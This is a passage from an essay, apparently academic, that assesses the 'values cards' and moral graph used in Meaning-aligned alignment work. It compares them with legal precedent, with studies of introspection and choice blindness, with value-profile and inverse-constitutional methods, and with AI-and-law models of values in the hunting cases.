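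The list also omits relative weight. The reason model records that homework outranked programming and friends together, even though it doesn't assign numbers to factors. The policies on "Igniting Curiosity" have no such ranking, although they can conflict. Suppose the boy is happily absorbed in his game and would probably love astronomy if someone pulled him away from the screen to look at the sky. The signs of curiosity he already shows favour letting him carry on, while the opportunity to guide him towards a passion favours interrupting him.

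Klingefjord and colleagues cite work by the philosophers Ruth Chang and Isaac Levi as showing how preferences could be calculated from values of roughly this kind. But calculating an answer for the parent would require knowing how well each reply does on each policy and how much of one policy to give up for another, and the card includes neither.

The designers write that a set of cards isn't enough to train a model on, because it doesn't show which value to prioritise when, and they add the graph to show this. But the vote that put "Igniting Curiosity" above "Inspiring Discipline" ranked whole cards and not the policies inside them. The losing card wouldn't have settled the matter anyway. Its policies are examples of discipline that can inspire the user, role models, strategies for instilling discipline, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions. A parent could follow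 them by limiting the boy's computer use, or by leaving it unrestricted on condition that he finishes the program he has started.

The least obvious omission is what the participant thought curiosity outweighed. The participant may have known that the boy would fall behind at school and decided that curiosity mattered more, or may never have considered it. In the reason model, the losing factors help determine when a later case can be distinguished. The panel could distinguish its homework rule for the boy who talks to his father online because the record showed that no such fact had come up in the original case. If a later user's child is about to fail the school year, a reader of "Igniting Curiosity" can't tell whether this is a new consideration, which would justify an exception, or one that the participant had already rejected. Making an exception may still be right, but it wouldn't be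 distinguishing, because there is no earlier decision to compare the new facts with.

The result model of precedent doesn't use the court's reasons, but it does require the facts and outcome of a case. A values card contains neither, so it lacks even the information that a verdict without reasons would provide.

In training, a rater who faithfully applied "Igniting Curiosity" would have no reason to prefer a reply that advises limiting the computer over one that advises leaving it alone. If the trained model still came to favour limits, that preference would have come from the raters' own opinions about screens or from what the model had learned before. Klingefjord and colleagues say the format makes it relatively easy to determine which response best adheres to a value. That may be true when one of the responses ignores the value. They report no ratings of replies that respect the same value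 but give opposite advice, though this would be easy to test.

### Policies that rule replies out

The designers could answer that "Igniting Curiosity" is easy to criticize and that other attentional policies guide a model much more firmly. They would have a good point. One policy they collected for the message from the Christian girl was whether ChatGPT can encourage her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. This policy favors a particular kind of reply. "You should keep the baby" and "You should have the abortion" both plainly break it, and even a rater with strong opinions about abortion could see this.

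It differs from the policies about curiosity because it describes what ChatGPT does in answering. Readers can see in the reply itself whether it pushes the girl towards one option, whereas curiosity is a state that advice might or might not produce in a boy, and people can argue about the causes indefinitely. This suggests, as a rough rule, that cards about how to speak to someone will settle more than cards about what the person should end up doing or feeling, though nobody seems to have tested this.

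The designers' three cards for "honesty" fit the pattern. In outline, Klingefjord and colleagues word them like this:

| Card | Aim | What the person attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Match the firmness of a statement to the evidence, and change one's mind readily | Doubts that come from the limits of one's methods; the edges of one's understanding; the difference between fact and speculation; the purpose felt in revising a belief when evidence counts against it |
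| Honest Exchange | Notice how words could mislead, and invite the other person's view | Precise phrasing; enough detail to do justice to the topic; chances to admit what one doesn't know; openings for the other person to contribute |
| Embodied Authenticity | Speak and act in line with one's authentic self, even when it is hard | Bodily openness or constriction; whether words resonate or clash with an inner sense of truth; chances to speak from the heart despite the risk; a feeling of being settled |

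Suppose a woman has gone three weeks without a migraine since starting a herbal supplement, and she asks a friend whether it cured her. The friend, who sincerely believes in herbal medicine, answers, "Yes, it cured you." By "Embodied Authenticity", this answer is honest because the friend means every word. "Epistemic Humility" rules it out as dishonest, because migraines come and go and three weeks is weak evidence. By "Honest Exchange", the friend should at least have asked what the woman meant by "cured", in case she was thinking of stopping her prescribed medication. The cards show that people who value honesty would disagree about this answer, which someone who had recorded only the word "honesty" could not have predicted.

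A holding would not necessarily do better here. A court might hold that a seller who tells a customer that a supplement cures migraines, without evidence, is liable for the customer's loss. That would settle a good many disputes about sellers, but it would be of little use to the friend, who sold nothing. "Epistemic Humility" applies to both of them, and to a chatbot. (A chatbot would have more trouble with "Embodied Authenticity", which depends on having a body. The designers acknowledge that the best values for a language model may sometimes differ from the best values for a person.)

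So their claim that attentional policies are never "nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid" is about right for the honesty cards. Their main evidence for it is a conversation between one of the three designers and GPT-4 about a child who doesn't want to take his Ritalin. GPT-4 was to retrieve suitable cards from the graph, reason about which policies applied, and follow them in its replies. For comparison, they gave the same conversation to Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and had it choose the most relevant principle from its written constitution at each turn. They complain that the constitution's principles are vague. Some principles in this literature are, such as an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

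But one of the principles that Claude selected was to prefer the response that seems least like medical expertise and offers no medical advice. A rater could apply this principle easily, though it is rather timid and the designers can reasonably think it unhelpful to a worried parent. Both "Stop giving him the Ritalin" and "Keep giving it to him" violate it. It settles more than "Igniting Curiosity" would about the question the parent most wanted answered. The designers' comparison shows that cards can be much more specific about what to notice. But a model can be given very specific things to notice and still have no guidance on what to answer, and a single conversation conducted by one of the designers can't show how often this happens.

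Firm policies also leave some cases unsettled. Suppose the girl adds that her boyfriend is threatening to leave her unless she has the abortion. ChatGPT could encourage her to make her own choice by warning her about the pressure, but the boyfriend, for one, would see the warning as pushing an agenda. Or suppose she says she is bleeding heavily. Nearly everyone would want ChatGPT to tell her to go to a hospital at once rather than wait for her to choose. A court that had ruled for autonomy in a case without an emergency could distinguish that ruling, since the emergency would be a new factor. The person applying the policy has to rely on common sense, which is probably good enough for the bleeding but much less reliable for the boyfriend's threat.

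The policies that the designers collected from the other side of the abortion debate are also about how to treat the girl. One is whether ChatGPT can help her see her life through the eyes of someone older. A reply that suggested she talk to her grandmother and then make up her own mind would satisfy both this policy and the one about her own choice. No such reply would satisfy both of the slogans behind the policies, "Pro-choice" and "Follow the word of the religious leader". Finding policies that one reply can satisfy is a real achievement, and it's why the designers prefer values to rules. But the same reply shows how much the policies leave open. The grandmother might advise the girl for or against an abortion, and a participant who cared above all that she not have one would find no advice against it in the reply.

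### Counting for an answer and deciding it

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls a reason contributory when it gives some support to an action, and other reasons can add to that support or outweigh it. The original boy's bad sleep was a contributory reason for limiting his computer time, but the example doesn't show whether it was also decisive. Even the undone homework might not have been decisive. The panel said the homework was enough to outweigh the programming and the friends, but if the bad sleep would have been enough too, the panel would have advised a limit even if he had done his homework.

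An attentional policy comes earlier in the process than a contributory reason. "SIGNS of genuine curiosity in the user" identifies something that might provide a reason for a reply, but it isn't yet a reason for any reply. A policy like the one about the girl's own choice is closer to a contributory reason, since it counts against any reply that steers her, but the card doesn't specify how much would be needed to outweigh it.

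The designers take their broad definition of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. As Klingefjord and colleagues explain, Taylor thinks of values as a language for evaluating options, with which people can describe one option as noble and another as mundane, or one as powerful and another as weak. A card offers this kind of language. A parent who has absorbed "Igniting Curiosity" will see more in the choice about the computer than obedience and disobedience, and may come to think of confiscating it as rather drab. But two parents who share this language can still disagree about whether the limit is caring or stifling.

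Dancy's work also suggests a serious defence of leaving open which way a consideration counts. He argues that a consideration that favours an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If so, it would be wrong to write on the card that signs of curiosity favour leaving the computer alone, because for some boys they don't. The reason model, in which each factor always favours the same side, would then be too rigid for the choices people bring to a chatbot. But a court can report which way a consideration counted in the case it decided without claiming that it always counts that way. The participants in the parenting scenario were also considering a particular case, and each could have said which way the boy's curiosity counted there.

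A list of things to attend to has a clear advantage in finding out the facts. A court receives evidence from two parties who each have an interest in bringing up whatever helps them, while a chatbot receives two sentences from a tired parent. Mullins imagines a dispute about an airline that refuses to carry a passenger's dog, and asks what a court should conclude if it doesn't know whether the dog was on a leash. Treating missing information as proof that a factor is absent would be safe for some factors and unsafe for others. The parent's message likewise doesn't mention how the boy sleeps, who his friends are or what he does on the computer. The homework rule, applied mechanically, would produce advice without anyone asking about any of this. A chatbot that followed "Igniting Curiosity" would have a reason to ask what the boy does on the computer before giving advice. If the parent replied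 that the boy was teaching himself to program, the chatbot would know more about him, but it still couldn't determine from the card whether to recommend a limit.

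## Whether the stated considerations are the ones that decided

A values card might leave open what ChatGPT should advise and still be right about what moved the participant. Lawyers have a test for separating what decided a case from everything else in the judgment, which the American legal scholar Eugene Wambaugh described in his 1892 textbook *The Study of Cases*. The reader picks a proposition that the court seems to have relied on, reverses it, and asks whether the court could have reached the same decision had it believed the reverse. If it could, the original proposition wasn't the holding. Lord Denning's remark in *Merritt v Merritt* about couples who are only about to separate fails the test, since Mrs Merritt would have won even if he had believed the opposite about them.

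The test fails when a court gives two reasons and either would have been enough. If a reader reverses one, the other still supports the decision, so under the test neither is the holding. But English courts treat both as binding.

### Removing a feature from the scenario

MGE doesn't use Wambaugh's test, but a researcher could adapt it to values cards by removing from the scenario something the card mentions and asking whether the participant's verdict changes. For example, the researcher could ask the participant who wrote the "Religious Adherence" card for a verdict on the Christian girl's message, and then on the same message from a girl who says she has no religion. Since this participant believed that the baby feels pain and has a soul, she would presumably say "Don't do it" both times. The girl's religion, which is all the card is about, would then not have decided the verdict.

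The new message has to state that the girl isn't religious, because participants may assume she is if the researcher only deletes the word "Christian". Removing one feature can also change others. A girl with no religion probably has no pastor to talk to and no devout parents to disappoint, and either difference might change a verdict. The researcher should also remove features in pairs, because two considerations can each be enough to support a verdict. Suppose a boy neglects his homework and sleeps badly, and a participant wants to limit his computer time. The participant might keep that verdict when either problem is removed and give it up only when both are.

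Some considerations aren't features of the scenario, so a researcher can't vary them by rewriting it. A researcher can make the girl six or thirty weeks pregnant, which may change whether a participant thinks the baby feels pain, but can't write a message in which the baby has no soul. Wambaugh's original version suits such a belief better, because the researcher would ask the participant what she would say if she believed the opposite, though a sincere believer may be unable to imagine that.

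Klingefjord and colleagues come close to suggesting research of this kind when they note that, if values are criteria people use in choosing, one can "even study the role of their values in their choices". Their published trial did not do so. Each participant discussed one scenario, and nobody changed the facts to see whether the answer would change. Participants also voted on cards from other scenarios, but this changed only the cards they considered.

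Each way of running the test has a drawback. Asking the same person twice is easy, but she can tell what the researcher is looking for and may keep her answers the same for the sake of consistency. A researcher could instead show the Christian girl's message to a randomly chosen half of the participants and the other girl's message to the rest. No participant would then see both messages, but the result would describe the group and not any one participant's reason. Giving each person dozens of altered cases would show what moves that person, but it would turn a 15-minute interview into an afternoon's work.

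If people could reliably report what had moved them, interviewers could skip all this and just ask.

### What people know about their own reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people mostly cannot identify the considerations that decided their choices. As Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) summarize the view in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people are largely unaware of the factors and mental operations behind most of their choices, and their explanations are largely inferences after the fact. Someone who explains a choice may be relying on their culture's general beliefs about why people choose such things. Such an explanation can be correct, but an onlooker could have given it just as well. GPT-4 could too, since it can probably write a plausible card from a participant's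 opening message without an interview.

The sceptics' most vivid evidence comes from experiments on "choice blindness". *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts the first of these, in which participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces and then explained their choice while holding its picture. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenters used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time. Some justified their choice by features that only the substituted face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one.

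*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people know their moral opinions better than their preferences on something as trivial as a face. In Sweden, 160 people walking through a park rated 12 statements on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated statements on current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

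As participants turned the pages, a slip of paper on the first page stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two statements. The experimenters then asked them to turn back to that page, read three of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should.

Participants corrected slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters, who did not know the participants' original answers, read transcripts of the participants' explanations and judged which side each one supported. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their own opinion at least once. People with more extreme ratings noticed reversals more often, but even among statements rated 1 or 9, almost a third of the reversals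 went uncorrected. Participants who said that they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than the others.

These results are troubling for any method that treats a fluent explanation as evidence of a reason, since the arguments for the reversed opinions cannot have produced the original ratings. People's explanations of their real opinions may still be true. The trick gave participants a false record in what looked like their own handwriting, and a person who trusts such a record may sincerely look for the best case for it. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that most attitudes aren't real, and suggest that the results may reveal an openness to change that would otherwise be hard to see.

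MGE interviews share a worrying feature with the experiment, in which the experimenter summed up a rating for participants before they explained it ("so you do agree that..."). MGE's chatbot also sums up people's views before asking them to go on. The participant in the abortion interview accepted the chatbot's claim that she attends to her own fear and worry when making decisions, and based her next answer on it. A card is, if anything, easier to accept than a reversed opinion, because it contains no verdict that might look wrong. MGE's designers could measure the problem by occasionally showing participants a card from someone whose opening message had taken the other side, and counting how many approve it.

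The more favourable evidence comes from Morris and colleagues. (Klingefjord and colleagues cite an earlier study by Morris, on how people generate options, among the research behind their theory of attentional policies.) In the newer study, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic, which varied from one choice to the next. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights participants had actually used, which they estimated by fitting models to the choices.

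Reported weights matched estimated weights well. For the average participant, the correlation between them was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes and 0.57 in one with films, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The researchers also described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Senior faculty were the furthest off, predicting 0.32.

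Morris and colleagues also checked whether participants were merely applying shared beliefs about how people choose. They showed new participants all the choices one person had made and paid them according to how accurately they estimated that person's weights. The choosers' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights estimated from their choices as these observers' answers did for homes, and five times as much for films. So the choosers knew something about their reasons that observers with the same evidence didn't.

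About half of the participants in the experiments with homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those participants were excluded. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% picked the right method, against 17% by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured, including questionnaires about introspection, predicted it consistently. An interviewer therefore couldn't identify the reliable participants by asking them how well they know themselves.

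Accurate reporting was easier in these experiments than it would be in an MGE interview. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, gave them the list of attributes, and asked for their reports straight after 100 similar choices. An MGE participant discusses one message, has no list, and may have to think back to a decision she made in college. People also have less reason to deceive themselves about a kitchen than about abortion. The participants' accurate reports were about how much each attribute had counted, which MGE's chatbot doesn't set out to ask. The experiments suggest that it should. A chatbot that listed the girl's age, her faith and the stage of her pregnancy, and asked how much each had mattered, would be relying on an ability that people have shown.

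*People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* could reconcile the two kinds of evidence, because it links made-up explanations to decisions that had little internal basis. The better detection of reversals at the ends of Hall's scale would fit this, although, as Hall and colleagues point out, the trick also moved extreme ratings further, which made those reversals easier to spot. If the idea is right, participants with long-held views on abortion may know their reasons fairly well. Those who picked the question about the January 6 rioters' weapons, on which few people have a settled view, may be making up more of theirs.

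### From weights to a decisive consideration

Even perfect knowledge of one's weights wouldn't identify the consideration that decided a particular case. Morris and colleagues fitted several models, some of them shortcuts that simplify the calculation. In the full "classically rational" model, a person in effect compares home A with home B by adding up the differences between them, each multiplied by its weight:

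D = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + ... + w₉(a₉ − b₉),

where w is the weight of an attribute and a and b are its values for the two homes. She picks A if D is greater than zero. An attribute was decisive if D would change sign without it.

Someone choosing between two homes might give weights of 6 to quiet, 5 to size and 3 to the kitchen (the numbers are invented, and no other attributes matter to her). Home A is one unit quieter and one unit larger than home B, but its kitchen is one unit worse. A's weighted advantage, D, is 6 + 5 − 3 = 8, so she picks A. Without the difference in quiet, D would be 2, and without the difference in size it would be 3. She would pick A in both cases, so neither consideration was decisive alone. If the two homes were equally quiet, D would be 5 − 3 = 2, and she would still pick A. Removing the difference in size would then lower D to −3, and she would pick B.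 Size would therefore decide the choice, although she cares more about quiet.

Her weights are the same in both choices, and only the homes have changed. So even with an exact numerical record of what matters to a person, you can tell which consideration was decisive only if you also know the facts of the case. A court's judgment includes those facts, while a values card includes neither the facts nor the weights.

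### Predicting judgments from written values

A researcher can also check a written value without trusting anyone's introspection, by seeing how well it predicts the person's other judgments. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025). One language model read some of a person's ratings, such as whether a chatbot's replies were toxic, and wrote a short "value profile" describing the values that seemed to lie behind them. A second model used the profile to predict the person's ratings of other items.

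To score the profiles, Sorensen and colleagues compared three versions of the predicting model. One knew nothing about the rater, one had the profile, and one had the rater's earlier ratings themselves. The share of useful information that the profile preserved is

(L₀ − Lₚ) / (L₀ − Lₑ),

where L₀, Lₚ and Lₑ are the average prediction errors with no information, with the profile and with the earlier ratings as examples. If the errors were 1.00, 0.93 and 0.90, the profile would have preserved 0.07 out of 0.10, or 70%. On the four large datasets they used, the best profiles preserved more than 70%. This doesn't mean that they predicted 70% of ratings correctly. It means that a short text carried most of what the model could learn about a person from the ratings behind it.

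That is encouraging for values cards, which are also short texts in ordinary language. But Sorensen and colleagues inferred their profiles from verdicts, whereas MGE's cards come from conversations. They mention that a profile could come from an interview instead, but they didn't test this. The texting study by Yun and colleagues gives some reason to expect weaker predictions from conversations. The profiles in Sorensen and colleagues' study also contain phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language", which make it obvious which way the person will lean. And the dataset of moral judgments is less relevant than it sounds, because Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in it, rather than each person, as a separate rater.

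*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with pairs of replies in which somebody has marked the better one. A language model proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The procedure merges near-duplicates, tests how often each remaining principle picks the marked reply, and keeps the best principles. A language model then judges new pairs by these principles alone, and the researchers count how often it agrees with the original choices.

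One of their tests used people's ordinary preferences between chatbot replies. The principles didn't improve the predictions, because the model already agreed strongly with the human choices. The researchers then flipped every choice, so that the worse reply counted as the better one. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the flipped choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With principles that it had worked out from 65 flipped pairs, it agreed with 66% of the choices in a fresh set. In a larger version with 324 pairs for each step, it agreed with 34% without principles and 61% with them.

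The first of these results suggests a problem with testing values cards this way. A model that predicts a participant's judgments well after reading her card might have predicted them equally well without it. This would be especially likely for cards about respecting people's autonomy, because chatbots already lean that way. A card that helps one model predict well may also fail with another. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, did no better than chance on the flipped choices when given the same principles that had helped GPT-4o.

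A written value can predict a person's judgments without being what decided them. Sorensen and colleagues found that political affiliation was highly predictive in a survey of Americans' opinions, yet hardly anyone who opposes a tax thinks the reason is "because I am a Republican." Affiliation predicts the opinion because it tends to go along with whatever the reason is. Similarly, if most of the boys a participant judges both neglect their homework and sleep badly, a card about sleep will predict her verdicts about as well as a card about homework, whichever of the two she cares about. Only her verdicts on boys with just one of these problems can show which it is.

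Both research teams acknowledge the difficulty. Findeis and colleagues call their principles a "lossy" and non-unique summary of the data. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values could support the same ratings, and that the model may select one of them arbitrarily. They also show that changing a profile changes the predictions in sensible ways. Asked about someone who chooses not to get a vaccine, the model gave a 92% chance of a "moral" rating when the profile stressed individual liberty, and a 94% chance of "immoral" when it stressed the collective good. But that experiment shows how the profile's text affects the model's predictions. To find out what moves the person being modeled, a researcher has to vary the case and see how that person's own ratings change.

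In one test, Findeis and colleagues knew what had decided the choices because they had made up the preferences themselves, from principles such as "prefer cats over dogs" and "select lemon over raspberry ice-cream". Their procedure often recovered principles close to the originals. Nobody can make the same comparison for real people, because the principles behind their choices aren't known in advance.

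We learn more when a card fails to predict. If a participant's card makes no difference to predictions about many varied cases, the considerations on it probably don't influence her much. Even then, one of them might have decided the case she discussed and been irrelevant in all the others, just as size decided between the two homes when they were equally quiet.

### Do judges state the reasons that moved them?

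It would be unfair to fault participants for failing to identify the considerations that decided their choices, because judges can't do that either. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges a real appeal from an international tribunal, with small changes. Each judge saw one of two versions of a weak precedent and one of two defendants, who differed in legally irrelevant ways. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges affirmed the decision under appeal differed by 45 percent between the defendants. Law professors who heard about the design had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal considerations and policy, but not the defendants' characteristics.

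This result is striking, but the experiment was small. Spamann and Klöhn had 32 judges, who spent 55 minutes each on the case, so only about 16 considered each defendant. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, later gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case, but found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions. The law's influence was again hard to detect, with "at best weak evidence" that it mattered.

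*Can law students replace judges in experiments of judicial decision making* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools on the same case. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the law, while the students did the opposite. The design and the judges' results closely resemble those of the 2016 experiment, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmation. Still, the students' result suggests that the legal materials could influence a reader.

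The judges in the 2016 experiment wrote reasons, yet the defendant's characteristics still seem to have influenced them. Many lawyers expect the duty to write reasons to prevent such influence. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, describe the hope that writing makes judges deliberate more and follow the law more strictly, though they add that many judicial decisions come with no detailed reasons.

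Trained judges with most of an hour to spend on one case may therefore leave out what moved them, so values cards shouldn't be dismissed merely because ordinary people might do the same in 15 minutes. But the researchers could detect the omission only because the judges had given verdicts. They found that the verdicts for the two defendants differed, then checked whether the judges' reasons accounted for the difference. Someone who suspected that MGE participants were harder on a girl from one background than on a girl from another could compare the participants' cards, but would have no verdicts to check them against.

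### Reasons as commitments

A lawyer might answer that these experiments miss the point of a holding. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, and that giving one commits people, at least provisionally, to deciding other cases within its scope the same way. If a parent refuses one child a biscuit because dinner is in an hour, that child will object if the other gets one ten minutes later, and it makes little difference whether the parent's real motive was dinner or the noise the first child was making.

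On this view, a judge's stated reason can be a poor account of her psychology and still constrain later decisions. Suppose a judge dismisses an appeal because she finds the defendant repellent, but writes that precedent requires it. When a more likeable defendant appeals on the same ground, the prosecution can quote her opinion, and she has to follow it or explain in public why this case is different. Wambaugh's test fits this view. The reader applies it to the propositions in the judgment to find which ones the argument for the decision depends on. The reader would not consider the judge's dislike of the defendant, because it isn't in the text.

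The reply is good, but it depends on later judges treating the reason as a constraint, and the same experiments raise doubts about that. If precedents have no effect on what judges decide, a commitment to follow them is worth little to the next defendant. But the doubts shouldn't be exaggerated, because the precedent in the 2016 experiment was deliberately weak and the judges in a laboratory didn't have to worry about reversal by a higher court or criticism from lawyers. A judge who ignores a clear holding in a real case has to worry about both.

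A participant who approves a values card makes no comparable commitment. She won't decide the next girl's case, so she has no later verdict to keep consistent with the card, and she doesn't promise to stand by it. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was placed fairly. The designers welcome this willingness to be outranked as a sign of moral learning, and it may well be one. But a court that announced a holding and was equally content for later courts to prefer a different one would give the next litigant little to rely on.

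A developer could make the commitment instead, by training a model on the moral graph and publishing the cards, which would invite users to hold it to them. Users could then complain if the model pressed the girl to keep the baby despite a card about letting her make her own choice. That would be valuable, but the commitment would be the developer's rather than the participant's, and it would give no assurance that the card stated what had decided the participant's judgment. For that, the card has to be accurate as a report, and it isn't excused from this requirement as a holding is.

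The participant in the abortion interview treated her approval as a commitment when she objected that the values card was broader than her judgment. A judge does much the same when she objects that the reasoning in a colleague's draft opinion is too broad before agreeing to sign it. But the colleague must then narrow the reasoning or lose the judge's signature, whereas the chatbot left the card unchanged.

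## How values attached to precedents carry them to new cases

Even if a values card accurately states what moved the participant, someone still has to use it to answer a message the participant never saw. Researchers in AI and law, a field that builds computer models of legal reasoning, have worked on a version of this problem since the early 1990s. They attach to each precedent the social values the decision served, and use those values to settle cases that the precedent's facts leave open. The values in their models resemble the ones on cards, except that each comes with a decided case.

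The idea goes back to Donald Berman and Carole Hafner, who in 1993 called purposes the "missing link" in computer models of precedent. In *The Missing Link Revisited* (2002), Bench-Capon retells their argument, which rests on three wild-animal disputes that American law students commonly study.

### What the facts of the hunting cases settle

In *Pierson v Post*, Post was hunting a fox on open land with horse and hounds when Pierson killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and lost, because he had never had possession of the fox. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, Keeble made his living by luring wild ducks to his pond to shoot and sell. Hickeringill fired guns to scare the ducks away, purely out of malice, and Keeble won. In *Young v Hitchens*, both men were commercial fishermen. Young had spread a net half a mile long and almost closed it when Hitchens sped into the gap, spread his own net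 and took the fish. Young sued.

The researchers treat *Keeble*, *Pierson* and *Young* as part of one legal system, although *Keeble* is an English case and *Pierson* a New York one. They also suppose that *Young* is undecided and ask what the other two cases imply about it.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson* | None | Plaintiff had no possession | Defendant |
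| *Keeble* | Plaintiff was earning his living; he was on his own land | Plaintiff had no possession | Plaintiff |
| *Young* | Plaintiff was earning his living | Plaintiff had no possession; defendant was earning his living | To be decided |

The facts alone settle some later disputes. Another hunter who loses a fox as Post did will lose his case too, and another landowner in Keeble's position will win. *Young* is harder. Hitchens can cite *Pierson*, since Young hadn't landed the fish. Young can answer that he was earning his living, unlike Post, and that Keeble won without possession. Hitchens can reply that Keeble owned his pond, and that he himself was competing for fish, whereas Hickeringill only wanted to spoil the hunt. Neither side then has more facts to cite. Bench-Capon writes the precedents as rankings of combinations of factors, and finds that a victory for either fisherman would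 be consistent with them.

A stated reason of the kind in Horty's model wouldn't decide a case in which the defendant was also earning his living. Even if the court in *Keeble* had announced that a plaintiff who is earning his living wins, it would only have ranked Keeble's livelihood above his lack of possession. It never weighed a defendant's livelihood, so a later court could either distinguish the case or follow it, and the model provides no basis for choosing.

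### From factors to values

Berman and Hafner looked for that advice in the judges' opinions. The majority in *Pierson* wanted certainty, and feared that a right to sue over an animal one had merely chased would be "a fertile source of quarrels". The court in *Keeble* saw reason to encourage people who use decoys, because they help supply the nation's markets. These reasons make *Young* much easier to decide. The same fish reach the market whichever man lands them, so the reason for favouring Keeble doesn't apply. The need for a clear rule then decides the case for Hitchens, as it decided *Pierson*, and Hitchens did win in court.

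Bench-Capon and Sartor, in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (2003), turn this way of reading cases into a formal model. They describe each factor by a triple ⟨f, o, v⟩, where f is the factor, o is the outcome it favours, and v is the value that this outcome promotes when the factor is present. For the hunting cases they use four triples:

| Factor (f) | Outcome favoured (o) | Value promoted (v) |
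|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff was earning his living | Plaintiff wins | Productivity |
| Plaintiff was on his own land | Plaintiff wins | Enjoyment of property |
| Plaintiff had no possession | Defendant wins | Less litigation |
| Defendant was earning his living | Defendant wins | Productivity |

A rule connects one or more factors to the outcome they favour, and following it promotes the values of all its factors. If val(r) stands for the set of values that rule r promotes, then

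r₁ is preferred to r₂ if and only if val(r₁) is preferred to val(r₂).

In *Keeble*, the rule "he was earning his living, so he wins" conflicted with the rule "he had no possession, so he loses". Keeble won. On the simplest reading, the court preferred the rule about earning a living and therefore, by the formula, ranked productivity above reducing litigation. Because that ranking concerns values, it also applies to factors that were absent from *Keeble*.

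Suppose volunteers are netting fish from open water for a food bank, and a neighbour who dislikes them drives the fish away. None of the volunteers is earning a living, so a court that only matched facts would find nothing in *Keeble* to help them. But if lawyers agree that protecting people who gather food promotes productivity, the old ranking of productivity above less litigation applies to this new factor too, and the volunteers win.

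In *Young* the same ranking helps neither side. Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues, in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning with Legal Cases Using Values* (2013), present the dispute as a short debate. Young argues that a decision for him promotes productivity, that a decision for Hitchens promotes legal clarity (their name for less litigation), and that *Keeble* ranks productivity higher. Hitchens replies that he was earning his living too, so a decision for him also promotes productivity. Since either decision promotes productivity, the only difference is that a decision for Hitchens also promotes legal clarity. He therefore wins, although nobody has disputed that productivity is the more important value.

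### One set of verdicts, two opposite rankings

*Keeble* also allows a more complicated reading. Keeble was earning his living and was also on his own land, and perhaps he needed both to win. Bench-Capon and Sartor show that a lawyer for Hitchens could build a theory on this, in which productivity and property together outrank less litigation, but less litigation outranks productivity alone. This theory gives the right winner in all three cases, but so does the theory that ranks productivity above less litigation. The same verdicts therefore fit opposite rankings of these two values. The two theories would give different verdicts for a professional duck hunter on common land.

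Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest choosing between theories by how many precedents they explain, whether they are consistent, and how simple they are. They also dislike preferences that no precedent supports. The theory that needs both livelihood and land rests on one such preference, that less litigation outranks productivity. To give Hitchens the fish, the rival theory also needs an assumption, that productivity and less litigation together outrank productivity alone. Bench-Capon and Sartor decline to make it a general law that adding a good value makes a set of values better, plausible as that seems, because some values interfere with each other.

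Bench-Capon chooses more directly, by relying on the text of the judgment. He notes that it makes clear that Keeble's productive activity was crucial, though the facts alone might suggest that the pond was. So the value that carries *Keeble* to later cases depends on something very like a holding. If a law reporter had preserved only the facts, the winner and a list of values that English judges care about, the food bank's lawyer couldn't have known whether *Keeble* helped.

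Ranking the values one by one may not be enough either, because most decisions promote several. Suppose a court ranks innovation above competition and competition above clarity, and that deciding for one side would promote innovation while deciding for the other would promote competition and clarity. If the highest-ranked value decides, the first side wins. If the values are close in importance and the court counts them, the second side wins two to one. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe both methods and think different areas of law may need different ones. They add that two factors can promote the same value to different degrees. In a trade-secret dispute, for example, a company that revealed its secret in a public forum has damaged its claim more than one that told a few outsiders.

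### How a purpose widens a rule or narrows it

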